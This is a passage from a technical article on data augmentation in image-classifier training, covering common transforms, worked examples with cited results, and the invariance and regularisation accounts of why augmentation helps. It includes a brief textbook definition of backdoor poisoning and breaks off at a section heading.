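# Data augmentation in image training: generalisation, robustness and the security of the augmentation step

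## What image augmentation is and where it happens in training

Data augmentation means training a machine-learning model on altered copies of its training data. The training program randomly crops, mirrors, recolours or blends images as it feeds them to the model. The label usually stays the same, so a photograph of a cat shifted a few pixels to the left is still labelled "cat". Augmentation usually reduces a model's mistakes on new images, and nobody has to take or label more photographs. DeVries and Taylor (2017), in *Improved Regularization of Convolutional Neural Networks with Cutout*, already called it "almost ubiquitous" in computer vision. Statisticians also use the term for an unrelated method, which introduces auxiliary variables into a Bayesian calculation. Chen, Dobriban and Lee (2019), in *A Group-Theoretic Framework for Data Augmentation*, call this overlap unfortunate but keep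 the term because it is standard in deep learning.

It is less clear why augmentation helps. It may teach the model to ignore irrelevant changes, discourage it from fitting chance patterns in the training set, or act as more data. Augmentation also raises a security question, because code that can change every training image gives an attacker a convenient way to tamper with the model. Both questions depend on how training works.

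### How an image classifier learns

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. In current practice the function is a neural network, whose behaviour depends on its parameters, the millions of numbers that training adjusts. Training uses a set of examples, each an image paired with a label that names its class. CIFAR-10, a small dataset common in research, has 60,000 colour images of 32 × 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cat and dog; 50,000 of the images are for training. ImageNet-1k, the usual large benchmark, has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes.

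Training repeats one cycle. The program runs the model on a batch of examples, say 128, to score the possible labels for each one. A loss function turns the scores into a single number, which is low when the correct labels get high scores. The program then computes the gradient, which measures how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss, and adjusts each parameter slightly to lower the loss. An epoch is a full pass through the training set. With 50,000 images and batches of 128, an epoch takes 391 of these steps, and a run of 200 epochs takes about 78,000.

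This cycle minimises the average loss over the $n$ training examples,

$$R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta,x_i,y_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x_i$ for an image, $y_i$ for its label and $L$ for the loss. The developer wants something else, a low average loss over all the images that the source could produce, and cannot compute it because nobody has all those images. The two averages can drift far apart. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, point out that a network with about as many parameters as training examples can minimise $R_n$ trivially, by memorising the examples, and then behave badly everywhere else.

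Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training and measure the model's error on them. A model generalises if it does well on new data from the same source as its training data. The generalisation gap is its error on such new data minus its error on the training data. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun et al., 1998) reported that LeNet-5, a network that reads handwritten digits, had an error of 0.35% on the training images and 0.95% on the test images, a gap of 0.6 percentage points.

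A held-out test of this kind doesn't show how the model performs on data from elsewhere. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model trained on and the data it meets in use, and the digits provide an early example. The US standards agency NIST collected one set from Census Bureau employees for training and another from high-school students for testing. The employees' digits were much cleaner and easier to recognise. LeCun et al. thought that conclusions should not depend on which samples were used for training and which for testing, so they mixed the two sets. This removed the shift from the benchmark, but a system in use can still face one. Robustness is the degree to which a model keeps its accuracy under a shift, or when noise, blur or an attacker alters its inputs.

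### Where augmentation enters the loop

Augmentation changes the start of the training cycle. The program reads an image and its label from storage, applies one or more randomly drawn transforms (single operations, such as a crop or a colour change), and adds the resulting view of the image to the batch. The model receives only these views. In the next epoch, new random draws produce another view of the same image. The files on disk never change, and the program usually discards the views after the parameter update, so no copy of what the model trained on remains unless somebody adds code to save the views.

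Augmentation usually runs on the CPU while the GPU trains on an earlier batch, which is why DeVries and Taylor could describe their transform as virtually free. Transforms that blend several images can run after the batch is assembled. Zhang and colleagues, for example, mix each batch with a shuffled copy of itself.

Test images are not randomly augmented. *Towards Autonomous Aircraft Surveillance from Nanosatellites through On-Board Inference* (2026), a study of aircraft detection in satellite images, applies every transform only to the training set, so that the final results are measured on unaltered images and no altered copy of a test image leaks into training.

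The objective changes accordingly. Chen and colleagues write it as an average over examples and over transforms; in slightly simpler notation,

$$\bar R_n(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{t\sim Q}\big[L(\theta,\,t(x_i),\,y_i)\big].$$

$Q$ is the probability distribution from which the program draws a transform $t$. It determines which operations occur, how often and how strongly. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages the loss over all the views of one image, and the sum then averages over the images. The formula applies $t$ to the image but not to the label $y_i$, so it assumes that the transforms are label-preserving, meaning that they leave the correct label unchanged.

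Training programs draw one transform per image at each step instead of computing the inner average in full. The gradient from that draw is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the gradient of the whole expression. Augmented training is therefore ordinary training on a different objective, and whoever chooses $Q$ sets part of that objective.

### The transforms

Geometric transforms move pixels around through flips, rotations, shifts, changes of scale and, above all, crops. The most common crop is the random resized crop, also called the Inception crop after the network its inventors designed it for in 2015. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, calls it the de facto standard. The program randomly picks an area, typically between 5% and 100% of the picture, and a ratio of width to height between 3:4 and 4:3. It then cuts a rectangle with that area and ratio from a random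 place and resizes it to the model's input size.

Even this widely used crop comes in two versions. Chou compared two of the main software frameworks for training and found that PyTorch draws the area uniformly, in line with the original description, while TensorFlow draws the height uniformly. Drawing the height uniformly produces small crops more often, with a probability density for area $A$ roughly proportional to $1/\sqrt{A}$. The TensorFlow code had been essentially unchanged for nine years.

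Photometric transforms change an image's pixel values but not its layout. They adjust brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, or add blur or noise, which imitates differences in lighting and cameras.

Cutout erases part of the image. DeVries and Taylor pick a random pixel as the centre and set a square around it to zero, 16 × 16 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 8 × 8 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. They first normalise the images so that zero is the average value and the erased square does not distort the batch statistics. The square may extend past the edge of the image, which they found critical to good performance, probably because the model then sees some images that are nearly whole. Their first version erased the features that had produced the strongest activations inside the network, but they dropped it because random squares worked just as well.

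The mixing methods combine two examples. In mixup, the label becomes a list of numbers, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and the program averages the images and the labels with the same weight:

$$\tilde x=\lambda x_i+(1-\lambda)x_j,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_i+(1-\lambda)y_j.$$

The weight $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1 and comes from a Beta$(\alpha,\alpha)$ distribution. At $\alpha=1$ all values are equally likely. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, $\lambda$ concentrates near 0 and 1, and mixup approaches ordinary training. Mixing a dog image and a cat image at $\lambda=0.5$ produces something like a double exposure, labelled half dog and half cat. Zhang and colleagues found that mixing only pairs with the same label did not produce the gains.

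CutMix, which Yun, Han and colleagues (2019) introduced in *CutMix*, pastes where mixup blends:

$$\tilde x=M\odot x_A+(1-M)\odot x_B,\qquad \tilde y=\lambda y_A+(1-\lambda)y_B.$$

$M$ is a mask of ones with a rectangle of zeros in it, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. For an image of width $W$ and height $H$, the rectangle has sides $W\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ and $H\sqrt{1-\lambda}$, so it covers $1-\lambda$ of the area. With a 224 × 224 pixel dog picture and $\lambda=0.6$, a patch of about 142 × 142 pixels from a cat picture replaces 40% of the dog picture, and the new label is 0.6 dog and 0.4 cat. A rectangle near the border can run off the image and cover less than planned. An implementation can correct for that by setting the label from the area actually pasted, as in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* (2026).

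Both mixing methods change labels by design, so the formula for $\bar R_n$ above, which keeps $y_i$ fixed, does not cover them. The code that implements them must be able to change labels as well as pixels.

Yun and colleagues compared the erasing and mixing methods on ImageNet by training ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, for 300 epochs. With only the usual crops and flips, the network misclassified 23.68% of test images. Adding one further method lowered the error to 22.93% for Cutout, 22.58% for mixup and 21.40% for CutMix. The ranking is probably right, but the comparison may overstate CutMix's advantage over mixup. Yun and colleagues ran mixup at $\alpha=1$ after trying 0.5 and 1, whereas Zhang and colleagues had reported gains on ImageNet for values between 0.1 and 0.4 and underfitting for large ones. With $\alpha=0.2$ and 200 epochs, Zhang and colleagues had reduced the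 same network's error to 22.1%.

All these methods make a new example from one or two existing ones. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) adds a class of methods that draw on the whole dataset. This class covers generative augmentation, where a model learns what the data look like and produces new images.

### When a transform keeps the label

Whether a transform preserves the label depends on the task. A mirrored photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored handwritten 3 is no longer a 3, and a 6 turned upside down reads as a 9. LeCun et al. distorted their digits by shifting, scaling, squeezing and shearing them, and their list contains no flips. Changing the hue does no harm to a classifier of car models but could ruin one that separates ripe tomatoes from green ones.

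The strength of an augmentation also matters. A crop of 5% of a street scene may miss the bicycle that gave the image its label, but the program will still label the patch of pavement "bicycle", and nothing in the training loop detects the error. Zhang and colleagues write that ordinary augmentation depends on the dataset and requires expert knowledge, since it assumes that all the views of an image belong to one class. Someone builds that assumption into training by choosing the augmentation setting.

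### A worked example

The standard augmentation scheme for CIFAR-10, which DeVries and Taylor followed, pads each 32 × 32 image with 4 pixels of zeros on every side and cuts a random 32 × 32 window from the resulting 40 × 40 image. The window can start at 9 positions across and 9 down, which gives 81 possible crops. The scheme then mirrors the crop with a probability of one half. Each image therefore has 81 × 2 = 162 equally likely views, and the 50,000 training images have 50,000 × 162 = 8.1 million.

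A run of 200 epochs draws one view per image per epoch, or 10 million draws in total. Each image has 162 possible views, and on average its 200 draws include about 115 of them and miss the other 47. With Cutout added, the centre of the square can fall on any of 1,024 pixels, so each image has 162 × 1,024 = 165,888 possible views and repeats become rare.

The 8.1 million views show the same 50,000 scenes, a few pixels apart, so they are much less varied than 8.1 million separate photographs. They still improve accuracy substantially. On CIFAR-10, DeVries and Taylor trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, and measured an average test error over five runs of 10.63% without crops and flips and 4.72% with them. Adding Cutout reduced the error to 3.99%. On CIFAR-100, crops and flips alone reduced it from 36.68% to 22.46%.

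### From distorted digits to current recipes

The idea is older than deep learning's success with photographs. Chen and colleagues trace it at least to Henry Baird, who in 1992 described a pseudo-random generator that takes an image and a set of parameters and computes a degraded version of the image. LeCun et al. added 540,000 distorted copies to their 60,000 original training digits, and the test error of LeNet-5 fell from 0.95% to 0.8%. Extra training time cannot explain the gain, because the training run was no longer than before and the network processed each pattern only about twice. The gain was small, however, at roughly 15 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits, where the quoted uncertainty was about 0.1 percentage points, or 10 digits.

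AlexNet, which won the ImageNet competition in 2012, brought augmentation to large collections of photographs. Its developers randomly mirrored and cropped the images and shifted their colours within ranges derived from a statistical analysis of the dataset. Cutout and mixup followed in 2017, and CutMix in 2019. Later work also introduced policies such as AutoAugment, in which a search algorithm picks the operations.

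Current recipes combine these methods. Chou trained 522 small vision transformers, networks that process an image as a grid of patches, on ImageNet. The baseline uses the random resized crop, RandAugment (which applies a few operations drawn at random from a fixed menu) and mixup at $\alpha=0.2$. The best augmentation strength depended on the length of training. At 30 epochs, with the PyTorch crop, accuracy was 69.67% when crops had to cover at least a quarter of the image and 67.08% when they could cover as little as 2.5%. At 300 epochs, the 2.5% minimum did better, with 79.80% against 78.86%.

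Much published work starts from timm, a widely used library of image models with ready-made training recipes. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim et al., 2026) lists eight timm configurations, with training runs of 100 to 800 epochs. All eight use mixup, seven use CutMix, seven use RandAugment and five use random erasing, a close relative of Cutout. Mixing is so standard that in *TreemapMix* (2026), which adapts timm recipes, the configuration labelled "No Aug" switches off crops, flips, colour changes and erasing but still applies mixup and CutMix. Recipes for small images are similar. The "modern protocol" for CIFAR in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol* combines random crops, flips, AutoAugment and CutMix with slightly softened labels.

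### Poisoning and backdoors

Poisoning means altering what a model trains on to change what it learns. One possible aim is to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a feature chosen by the attacker, called the trigger. For example, an attacker could add a small yellow square to some training pictures of stop signs and change their labels to "speed limit". If the attack works, the trained model classifies ordinary stop signs correctly but classifies any stop sign with a yellow square as a speed-limit sign. A routine test does not expose the backdoor, because the model's clean accuracy, its accuracy on ordinary inputs without the trigger, stays high. The trigger success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger that the model classifies as the attacker intended. In this example, a person who compared the pictures with their labels could spot the false labels.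 In clean-label poisoning there are none to spot, because every training example keeps its original label. The attacker might add the yellow square only to pictures of real speed-limit signs and rely on the model to learn that the square means "speed limit".

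## The view that augmentation teaches invariance

The oldest explanation of augmentation is that it teaches a model invariance, meaning that the model's output stays the same when the input changes in a given way. When a training program presents a photograph of a cat and its mirror image, both labelled "cat", it penalises the model for any answer that depends on which way the cat faces. After enough such examples, the model should give nearly the same output for both. On this view, a developer who chooses flips and small shifts is specifying which differences between images are irrelevant, so the model doesn't have to work that out from the photographs alone.

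The loss function supports this view. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for a photograph of a cat and 0.5 for its mirror image. The losses are 0.11 and 0.69, and the augmented loss is their average, 0.40. A model that gave 0.7 for both views would have a lower loss, 0.36. Because the negative logarithm is convex, averaging a model's predictions over the two views never raises the augmented loss. So if the network can represent the averaged model, at least one of the best solutions is invariant. Without augmentation, the loss would include only the 0.11, and training would not directly penalise the prediction for the mirror image.

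### Orbits and orbit averaging

The argument extends to larger sets of transforms if they form a group. A group includes a transform that leaves the image unchanged, a way to undo each transform, and the result of applying any two in succession. Rotations by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group of four. The orbit of an image is the set of all views that the group produces from it. Under these rotations, most images have an orbit of four views, while a perfectly round ring has only one. The group produces the same orbit from every view in it, so an average over the orbit doesn't depend on the starting view.

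Many common augmentations do not form groups. Cropping and Cutout, for example, discard pixels that no later transform can restore. Chen and colleagues, who worked out the statistics of orbit averaging, treat erasing, mixing and adding noise as a different kind of method that smooths the data rather than exploiting a symmetry in it.

Their theory begins with an assumption about the data, not the model. Under exact invariance, transforming every image leaves the distribution of images and labels unchanged. For mirroring, this means that the source produces each cat photograph exactly as often as its mirror image. Now let $f(x)$ be any number computed from an example, such as its loss at fixed parameters, and let the orbit average be

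$$\bar f(x)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim Q}[f(gx)],$$

where $Q$ draws each transform $g$ in the group with equal probability. Chen and colleagues show that $\bar f$ has the same expected value as $f$, and that

$$\mathrm{Var}\,f(X)=\mathrm{Var}\,\bar f(X)+\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{Var}_g\,f(gX)\big].$$

The last term is the variation among views of the same image. It cannot be negative, so averaging lowers the variance or leaves it unchanged.

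Two views are enough to show the size of the effect. Let $A$ and $B$ be the losses on a photograph and its mirror image. Exact invariance gives them the same variance $s^2$. If their correlation is $r$, their covariance is $rs^2$, and

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{A+B}{2}\Big)=\frac{s^2+s^2+2rs^2}{4}=\frac{s^2(1+r)}{2}.$$

With $r=0.6$, the variance falls to $0.8s^2$. A second, unrelated photograph would reduce it to $0.5s^2$. If the model is already invariant, the two losses are identical, so $r$ is 1 and averaging does not reduce the variance. With $k$ views that all have correlation $r$ with one another, the variance is $s^2(1+(k-1)r)/k$. This never falls below $rs^2$, because more views of one photograph cannot remove the differences between photographs.

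Lower variance matters because training minimises an average over a finite sample. If that average fluctuates less from one sample to the next, its minimum should usually lie closer to the minimum of the true average loss. Chen and colleagues prove several versions of this. They also simulated a two-layer network with circular shifts as the group, and found that augmentation gave a gain in statistical efficiency of roughly $d/2$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. That network had quadratic activations and far fewer parameters than examples, so the result is weak evidence about modern image models. Chen and colleagues also describe the drop in variance as a natural form of regularisation, so their theorem is consistent with more than one explanation of why augmentation helps.

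### When the symmetry is only approximate

Real collections of photographs are seldom exactly symmetric. People take most pictures of dogs with the dog the right way up, and mirroring a shop front reverses the writing on it. In such cases averaging over the orbit shifts the expected value, and Chen and colleagues bound the shift by

$$\big|\mathbb{E}\bar f(X)-\mathbb{E}f(X)\big|\le\mathbb{E}_g\,W_1\big(f(gX),f(X)\big).$$

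$W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance the values in one distribution must move to turn it into the other. It is zero under exact invariance and grows as the transformed data become less like the originals.

Whether the lower variance outweighs this bias depends on the amount of data. Suppose that averaging two views still cuts the variance to $0.8s^2$ but adds a bias $b$. Over $n$ independent examples, the expected squared error of the average changes from $s^2/n$ to $0.8s^2/n+b^2$, so augmentation helps only while $b^2$ is less than $0.2s^2/n$. With a bias of $0.02s$, the benefit ends at 500 examples, because more data shrink the variance but not the bias. In the large-sample theorem of Chen and colleagues, the squared-bias term likewise grows in proportion to $n$ relative to the variance terms.

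A developer can reduce the bias by making the transforms milder, but this also gives up some of the benefit. Bouyahia, LeBlanc and Marchand (2026), in *The Geometry of Invariant Learning*, describe this trade-off using what they call the group diameter, the largest change that the transforms can make to an input. A larger diameter makes the model depend less on details of individual training examples, but it also moves the training distribution further from the real one. They tested their bounds on small greyscale images of digits and clothing, with slight rotations and shifts. Averages of this kind can also hide differences between classes, because the same augmentation may help some and hurt others.

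### Invariance by construction

A developer can also build the symmetry into the network through equivariance, which means that transforming the input transforms the output in a matching way, or $f(gx)=g\,f(x)$. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position, so shifting the image shifts the layer's output by the same amount. Averaging that output over all positions then gives a result that is invariant to shifts, apart from effects at the image's edges and from downsampling. Group-equivariant networks, which Cohen and Welling introduced in 2016, extend the design to quarter turns and reflections. Their layers apply each filter in each of these orientations and record the orientation as an extra dimension of the output.

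*Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) explains that if an invariant network classifies one view correctly, it classifies every other view in the orbit correctly, including views absent from training. This guarantee holds for any setting of the parameters, so it doesn't depend on how well training went. It suits images with no natural upright position, such as the satellite pictures, tissue slides and textures on which *On Making SE(2)-Invariant Networks Optimal* (2026) tests its networks.

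It also has drawbacks. Bouyahia and colleagues note that such designs are specific to a task and require a lot of computation, with each added type of transform adding another dimension. Enforcing the wrong symmetry exactly also does damage. *RECON* (2025) reports that an earlier method for rotating every image to a standard orientation merged the digits 6 and 9 into one.

Augmentation does not constrain a network's parameters, so a single trained network normally becomes only approximately invariant. Theorists have proved stronger results for special cases. In *Understanding Learning Invariance in Deep Linear Networks*, Duan and Montúfar (2025) studied networks whose layers only multiply by matrices. If such a network trains with squared error on every view in the orbit, it has the same best solution as a network with the invariance built in, and the loss can still fall from every other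 point where the gradient is zero. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) covers networks that learn a probability distribution over their parameters. If that distribution starts out symmetric, augmented training keeps the predictions equivariant throughout. For ordinary networks, *Boosting Data Augmentation with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2026) cites a proof that an infinite ensemble trained on fully augmented data is equivariant in expectation. None of these results covers the usual case of one nonlinear network that starts from random parameters.

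Averaging at test time closes much of the gap between augmented and equivariant networks. In the experiments in *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network trained with augmentation but not averaged at test time missed a performance target for every group of three or more transforms, while an equivariant network reached it. The augmented network matched the equivariant one when its outputs were also averaged over all the group's transforms of each test input. This match is expected mathematically, because the two procedures perform the same computation when the underlying network and training settings are the same.

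### What trained networks learn

The direct way to test the invariance view is to transform an input and measure how much the output or the internal representation changes. *SEIS* (2026) compares networks trained with and without affine augmentation, which includes rotation, scaling and shearing. In ResNet-18, the equivariance score of the internal representations was about 0.62 with augmentation and 0.45 without it. In a network that labels each pixel of an image, augmentation raised the invariance score in the narrowest part from about 0.09 to 0.18. Augmentation therefore changed the networks in the predicted direction, though the second network was still far from invariant. The rise in equivariance also doesn't fit a simple version of the invariance view, because it means that the augmented ResNet-18 preserved more information about an object's position and shape in its internal layers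 rather than just discarding it.

A network can learn a symmetry that is not built into its architecture. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites earlier work in which transformers trained with augmentation became more equivariant than convolutional networks. It also says that existing measures of equivariance involve ad hoc choices or suit only certain transforms and kinds of data, so scores from different studies are hard to compare.

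*SEIS* tested the networks on the same family of transforms used in training, which is the easiest case. Duan and Montúfar cite 2023 experiments by Moskalev and colleagues in which invariance learned through augmentation deteriorated rapidly as the data drifted from the training distribution. A network trained with an explicit penalty for changing its output kept its invariance much better under the same drift.

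### Transfer between classes

If a network learns that rotation doesn't matter for cats, it might apply the lesson to dogs. Zhou, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *Do Deep Networks Transfer Invariances Across Classes?*, tested this on Kuzushiji-49, a set of handwritten Japanese characters in 49 classes. They gave each training image one random transform and kept it fixed: a rotation, a change of background brightness, or a thickening or thinning of the strokes. They then removed images until the largest class had 4,828 and the smallest had 5, and repeated this with 30 random orderings of the classes by size. For each class they measured

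$$\mathrm{eKLD}=\mathbb{E}_{x,x'}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\hat P(\cdot\mid x')\big)\Big],$$

where $x'$ is a transformed version of $x$ and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the model's class probabilities for the two images differ. A fully invariant model scores zero.

For all three transforms, the networks were much less invariant on the small classes. Showing the small classes more often in the later part of training helped but left a clear gap. Zhou and colleagues also ran a version in which every class had the same number of original characters, and the larger classes differed only in having more transformed copies. The same trend appeared, so it came mainly from the variety of transforms seen in each class rather than the number of different characters.

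Augmentation avoids this failure by applying the transform to every class. When Zhou and colleagues used the true stroke transform as augmentation, average accuracy across classes rose from 39.5% to 53.6%. For background brightness, it rose only from 42.2% to 44.2%, with overlapping uncertainty ranges, so supplying the right invariance doesn't guarantee a large gain in accuracy. Developers also cannot write a simple transform for some irrelevant changes, such as a new background behind an animal. For those cases, Zhou and colleagues trained a generative model, without class labels, to imitate the variation in the whole dataset and applied it to the small classes. This raised accuracy on German traffic signs from 64.5% to 75.2% but did not improve it on iNaturalist, a much larger collection with 8,142 species.

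In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) trained networks on handwritten digits rotated to eight evenly spaced angles. The training set included all eight angles for nine of the digits but left out the upright pose for the remaining digit, say 5. A fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer all did well on ordinary test images but considerably worse on upright 5s. Training for more than 1,000 epochs didn't help. Performance on the missing pose improved when the training set included more angles, and with enough of them the networks classified it correctly.

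Perin and Deny explain this with a theory of infinitely wide networks, which predict a new image's label from its similarity to the training images. They take one image from each of two classes, arrange all the rotated views of both in a circle so that the classes alternate, and split the pattern of similarities into frequencies, as one would a sound wave. The error on a missing view is then

$$\varepsilon=\frac{\lambda_N^{-1}}{\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle}.$$

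Here $\lambda_N$ is the strength of the highest frequency, which alternates from one view to the next as the labels do, and $\langle\lambda^{-1}\rangle$ is the average of the inverse strengths over all frequencies. The error is small if the two classes are very different, which raises $\lambda_N$, or if the views lie close together, which raises the average in the denominator. In a network with the right invariance built in, some strengths are zero, so the denominator becomes infinite and the error falls to zero. Perin and Deny confirmed this for shifted digits with a convolutional network that averages over positions.

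According to this account, the networks interpolated the missing pose from neighbouring ones and did not learn a general rule about rotation. Accuracy improved gradually, without a sudden jump, as the angles became more closely spaced. The theory makes strong simplifications and the experiments used small images of digits, so they don't settle what very large models trained on varied photographs can do. The results are consistent with the conclusion of Zhou and colleagues that ordinary supervised training generalises an invariance only slightly beyond the examples that show it.

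### Predictions that set the view apart

If augmentation works by teaching invariance, its benefits should be specific to the transformation used. Rotating the training images should make a model less sensitive to rotation and help most on test images whose orientation was rare in the original training set. If augmentation merely discouraged the model from fitting chance patterns in the training data, there would be no reason to expect a larger benefit on those images.

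If augmentation helps by teaching invariance, it should also not matter how a network becomes invariant. A network with exact invariance built in should gain as much as one that learned it through augmentation, and any extra gain from augmentation would need another explanation. Later experiments tested this prediction directly. Adding the same transforms to the exactly invariant network's training cannot distinguish the explanations, because every transformed version of an image gives that network the same loss and gradient, so augmentation doesn't change its training.

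The idea that augmentation teaches invariance does not cover Mixup and CutMix. A blend of a dog and a cat is not a view of either animal, so it specifies no change that the model should ignore. Yet adding either method to crops and flips improved accuracy on ImageNet.

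## The view that augmentation works as regularisation

Cutout and mixup improve accuracy, although neither expresses a symmetry and the images they produce look unlike ordinary photographs. Lin, Kaushik and colleagues (2022) point out in *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* that methods that change the data this much cannot work by supplying new images from the same distribution. They may instead work as regularisation, which is anything in training that discourages a model from fitting accidents of its training set. A large network can memorise 50,000 fixed images, but memorising is much harder if the images change at random in every epoch, so the network has to rely on patterns that remain after the changes. On this view, augmentation improves accuracy by limiting memorisation, and almost any random change that leaves the class recognisable should limit it to some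 degree.

For simple models, randomly changing the input has exactly the same effect as adding a penalty to the loss.

### Noise as a penalty on the weights

The classical result comes from Christopher Bishop's 1995 paper on training with noise. Take a linear model, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products to give the output $w\cdot x$. Train it with the squared loss $(w\cdot x-y)^2$, and add independent noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$ to every pixel. For one draw of the noise $\varepsilon$, the loss is

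$$(w\cdot x+w\cdot\varepsilon-y)^2=(w\cdot x-y)^2+2(w\cdot x-y)(w\cdot\varepsilon)+(w\cdot\varepsilon)^2.$$

The middle term averages to zero because the noise does. In the last term, the products of noise from different pixels also average to zero, which leaves $s^2w_j^2$ for each weight. So

$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\big[(w\cdot(x+\varepsilon)-y)^2\big]=(w\cdot x-y)^2+s^2\|w\|^2.$$

Training on noisy images is therefore the same as training on clean images with a penalty on large weights, which is called ridge regression. With weights (3, 4) and $s=0.1$, the squared length of the weights is 25 and the penalty is $0.1^2 \times 25 = 0.25$.

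To see why this helps, suppose that two neighbouring pixels have almost the same value in every training image. The weights (3, 4), (3.5, 3.5) and (100, −93) then give almost the same output, since each pair adds up to 7. Their penalties are 0.25, 0.245 and about 186. The third pair magnifies the tiny difference between the two pixels roughly a hundredfold, which lowers the training loss if that difference happens to match the labels, but the large penalty from the noise discourages this kind of fit.

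Training a linear model with noise added to every pixel gives the clearest support for the regularisation view, because there is no useful invariance to learn. The model's output is unaffected by the noise only if all its weights are zero, and then the output doesn't depend on the image either. Any benefit must therefore come from the compromise between fitting the data and keeping the weights small.

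### Averaged features and a variance penalty

Dao, Gu and colleagues (2019), in *A Kernel Theory of Modern Data Augmentation*, extended the argument to other transforms. They studied kernel classifiers, which compute a fixed set of features $\phi(x)$ from each image and apply a linear model to them. Let $\psi(x)$ be the average of the features over all the views of an image. If the transforms change the features only slightly, the augmented loss is approximately

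$$\mathbb{E}_t\big[\ell(w\cdot\phi(t(x)),y)\big]\approx \ell(w\cdot\psi(x),y)+\tfrac12\,\ell''(w\cdot\psi(x))\,\mathrm{Var}_t\big[w\cdot\phi(t(x))\big].$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the averaged features. The second penalises variation in the model's output across views of the same image, weighted by the curvature $\ell''$ of the loss. For squared loss, the curvature is always 2 and the formula is exact. Bishop's result is the case where the features are the pixels and the transform is noise.

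Suppose a classifier with the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf})$ outputs $f=2$ for a photograph and $f=0$ for its mirror image, and the correct label is $y=1$. The two losses are 0.127 and 0.693, which average 0.410. The loss at the average output of 1 is 0.313. The penalty is half the curvature at that output (0.197) times the variance of the outputs (1), or 0.098, so the approximation gives 0.411. If the average output were 5, the penalty for the same variance would be about 30 times smaller, because the logistic loss is nearly flat where the model is confident. The curvature is the same for either label, so the penalty depends on the training images but not on their labels.

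Averaging the features and penalising variance both make the model less sensitive to the transform, so the two terms do not correspond neatly to two explanations of augmentation. The variance penalty is zero only when every view of a training image gets the same output. Dao and colleagues conclude that augmentation both induces invariance and reduces the model's complexity. The distinctive claim of the regularisation view is that the penalty can help even when the model stays far from invariant, or when the invariance is not a real property of the data.

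Dao and colleagues tested the formula on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, using rotations, crops and blurs. For the kernel classifier on MNIST, both terms mattered. With the variance penalty alone, test predictions disagreed with those of truly augmented training 6 to 9 times as much as they did with the full approximation. For LeNet, a small convolutional network that learns its own features, training on averaged features was very close to training with no augmentation, which led Dao and colleagues to suggest that the variance penalty may dominate in such networks. This supports the regularisation view, but only weakly, because it comes from one small network.

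Their results also suggest that penalising variation between views helps only when the penalty falls on the right kind of variation. On MNIST, rotations improved accuracy and flips reduced it, although both impose such a penalty.

### Where the penalty falls

Lin and colleagues' spectral analysis describes this regularisation for linear models with squared loss. If a transform leaves each image unchanged on average, the penalty is $w^\top C\,w$, where $w$ is the vector of model weights and $C$ is the covariance among views of the same image, averaged over the training set. Adding independent noise of variance $s^2$ to each pixel gives $C=s^2I$, which penalises every squared weight equally. Random masking erases each pixel with probability $\beta$ and scales up the others to compensate. Its penalty on weight $w_j$ is $\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}w_j^2$ times the mean square of pixel $j$, so a weight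 on a pixel that is always zero is not penalised.

The effect depends on how $C$ compares with the covariance of the data. The eigenvalues of the data covariance (its spectrum) measure how much the images vary along different directions in pixel space. In photographs, a few broad patterns of light and dark vary a lot and fine details vary little. Suppose that along some direction the data have variance $v$ and the views of a single image have variance $c$. In the simplest case, with plenty of data and directions that do not interact, augmentation multiplies the correct weight for that direction by $v/(v+c)$.

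Suppose the data has variance 100 in one direction and variance 1 in another. Noise of variance 1 multiplies the first weight by 0.99 and the second by 0.5. Masking with $\beta=0.2$ has a view variance equal to a quarter of the data variance in both directions, so it multiplies both weights by 0.8. If the target depends on the first direction and the second contains only chance patterns, noise halves the weight on the chance patterns and reduces the signal by only 1%, while masking reduces the signal by a fifth. If the target depends on fine detail in the second direction, noise does more damage than masking.

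Lin and colleagues describe augmentation as having two regularising effects. One is ordinary ridge regularisation, which in their analysis always helps by keeping the model from fitting noise. Its strength grows in proportion to the number of training examples, so it does not fade as a fixed penalty would. The other effect reshapes the spectrum of the data covariance and can help or hurt. Masking and Cutout tend to even out this spectrum, which gives less protection against error when a few strong directions carry the signal.

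The harm also depends on the task. Multiplying every prediction by 0.8 makes a regression model wrong on almost every example, but it doesn't change the decisions of a classifier that chooses between two classes by the sign of its output. This helps explain why Lin and colleagues found augmentation less harmful in classification than in regression, especially when the regression model had more parameters than training examples. In their experiments, masking and Cutout gave similar errors over a wide range of strengths.

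### Exact test errors for random features

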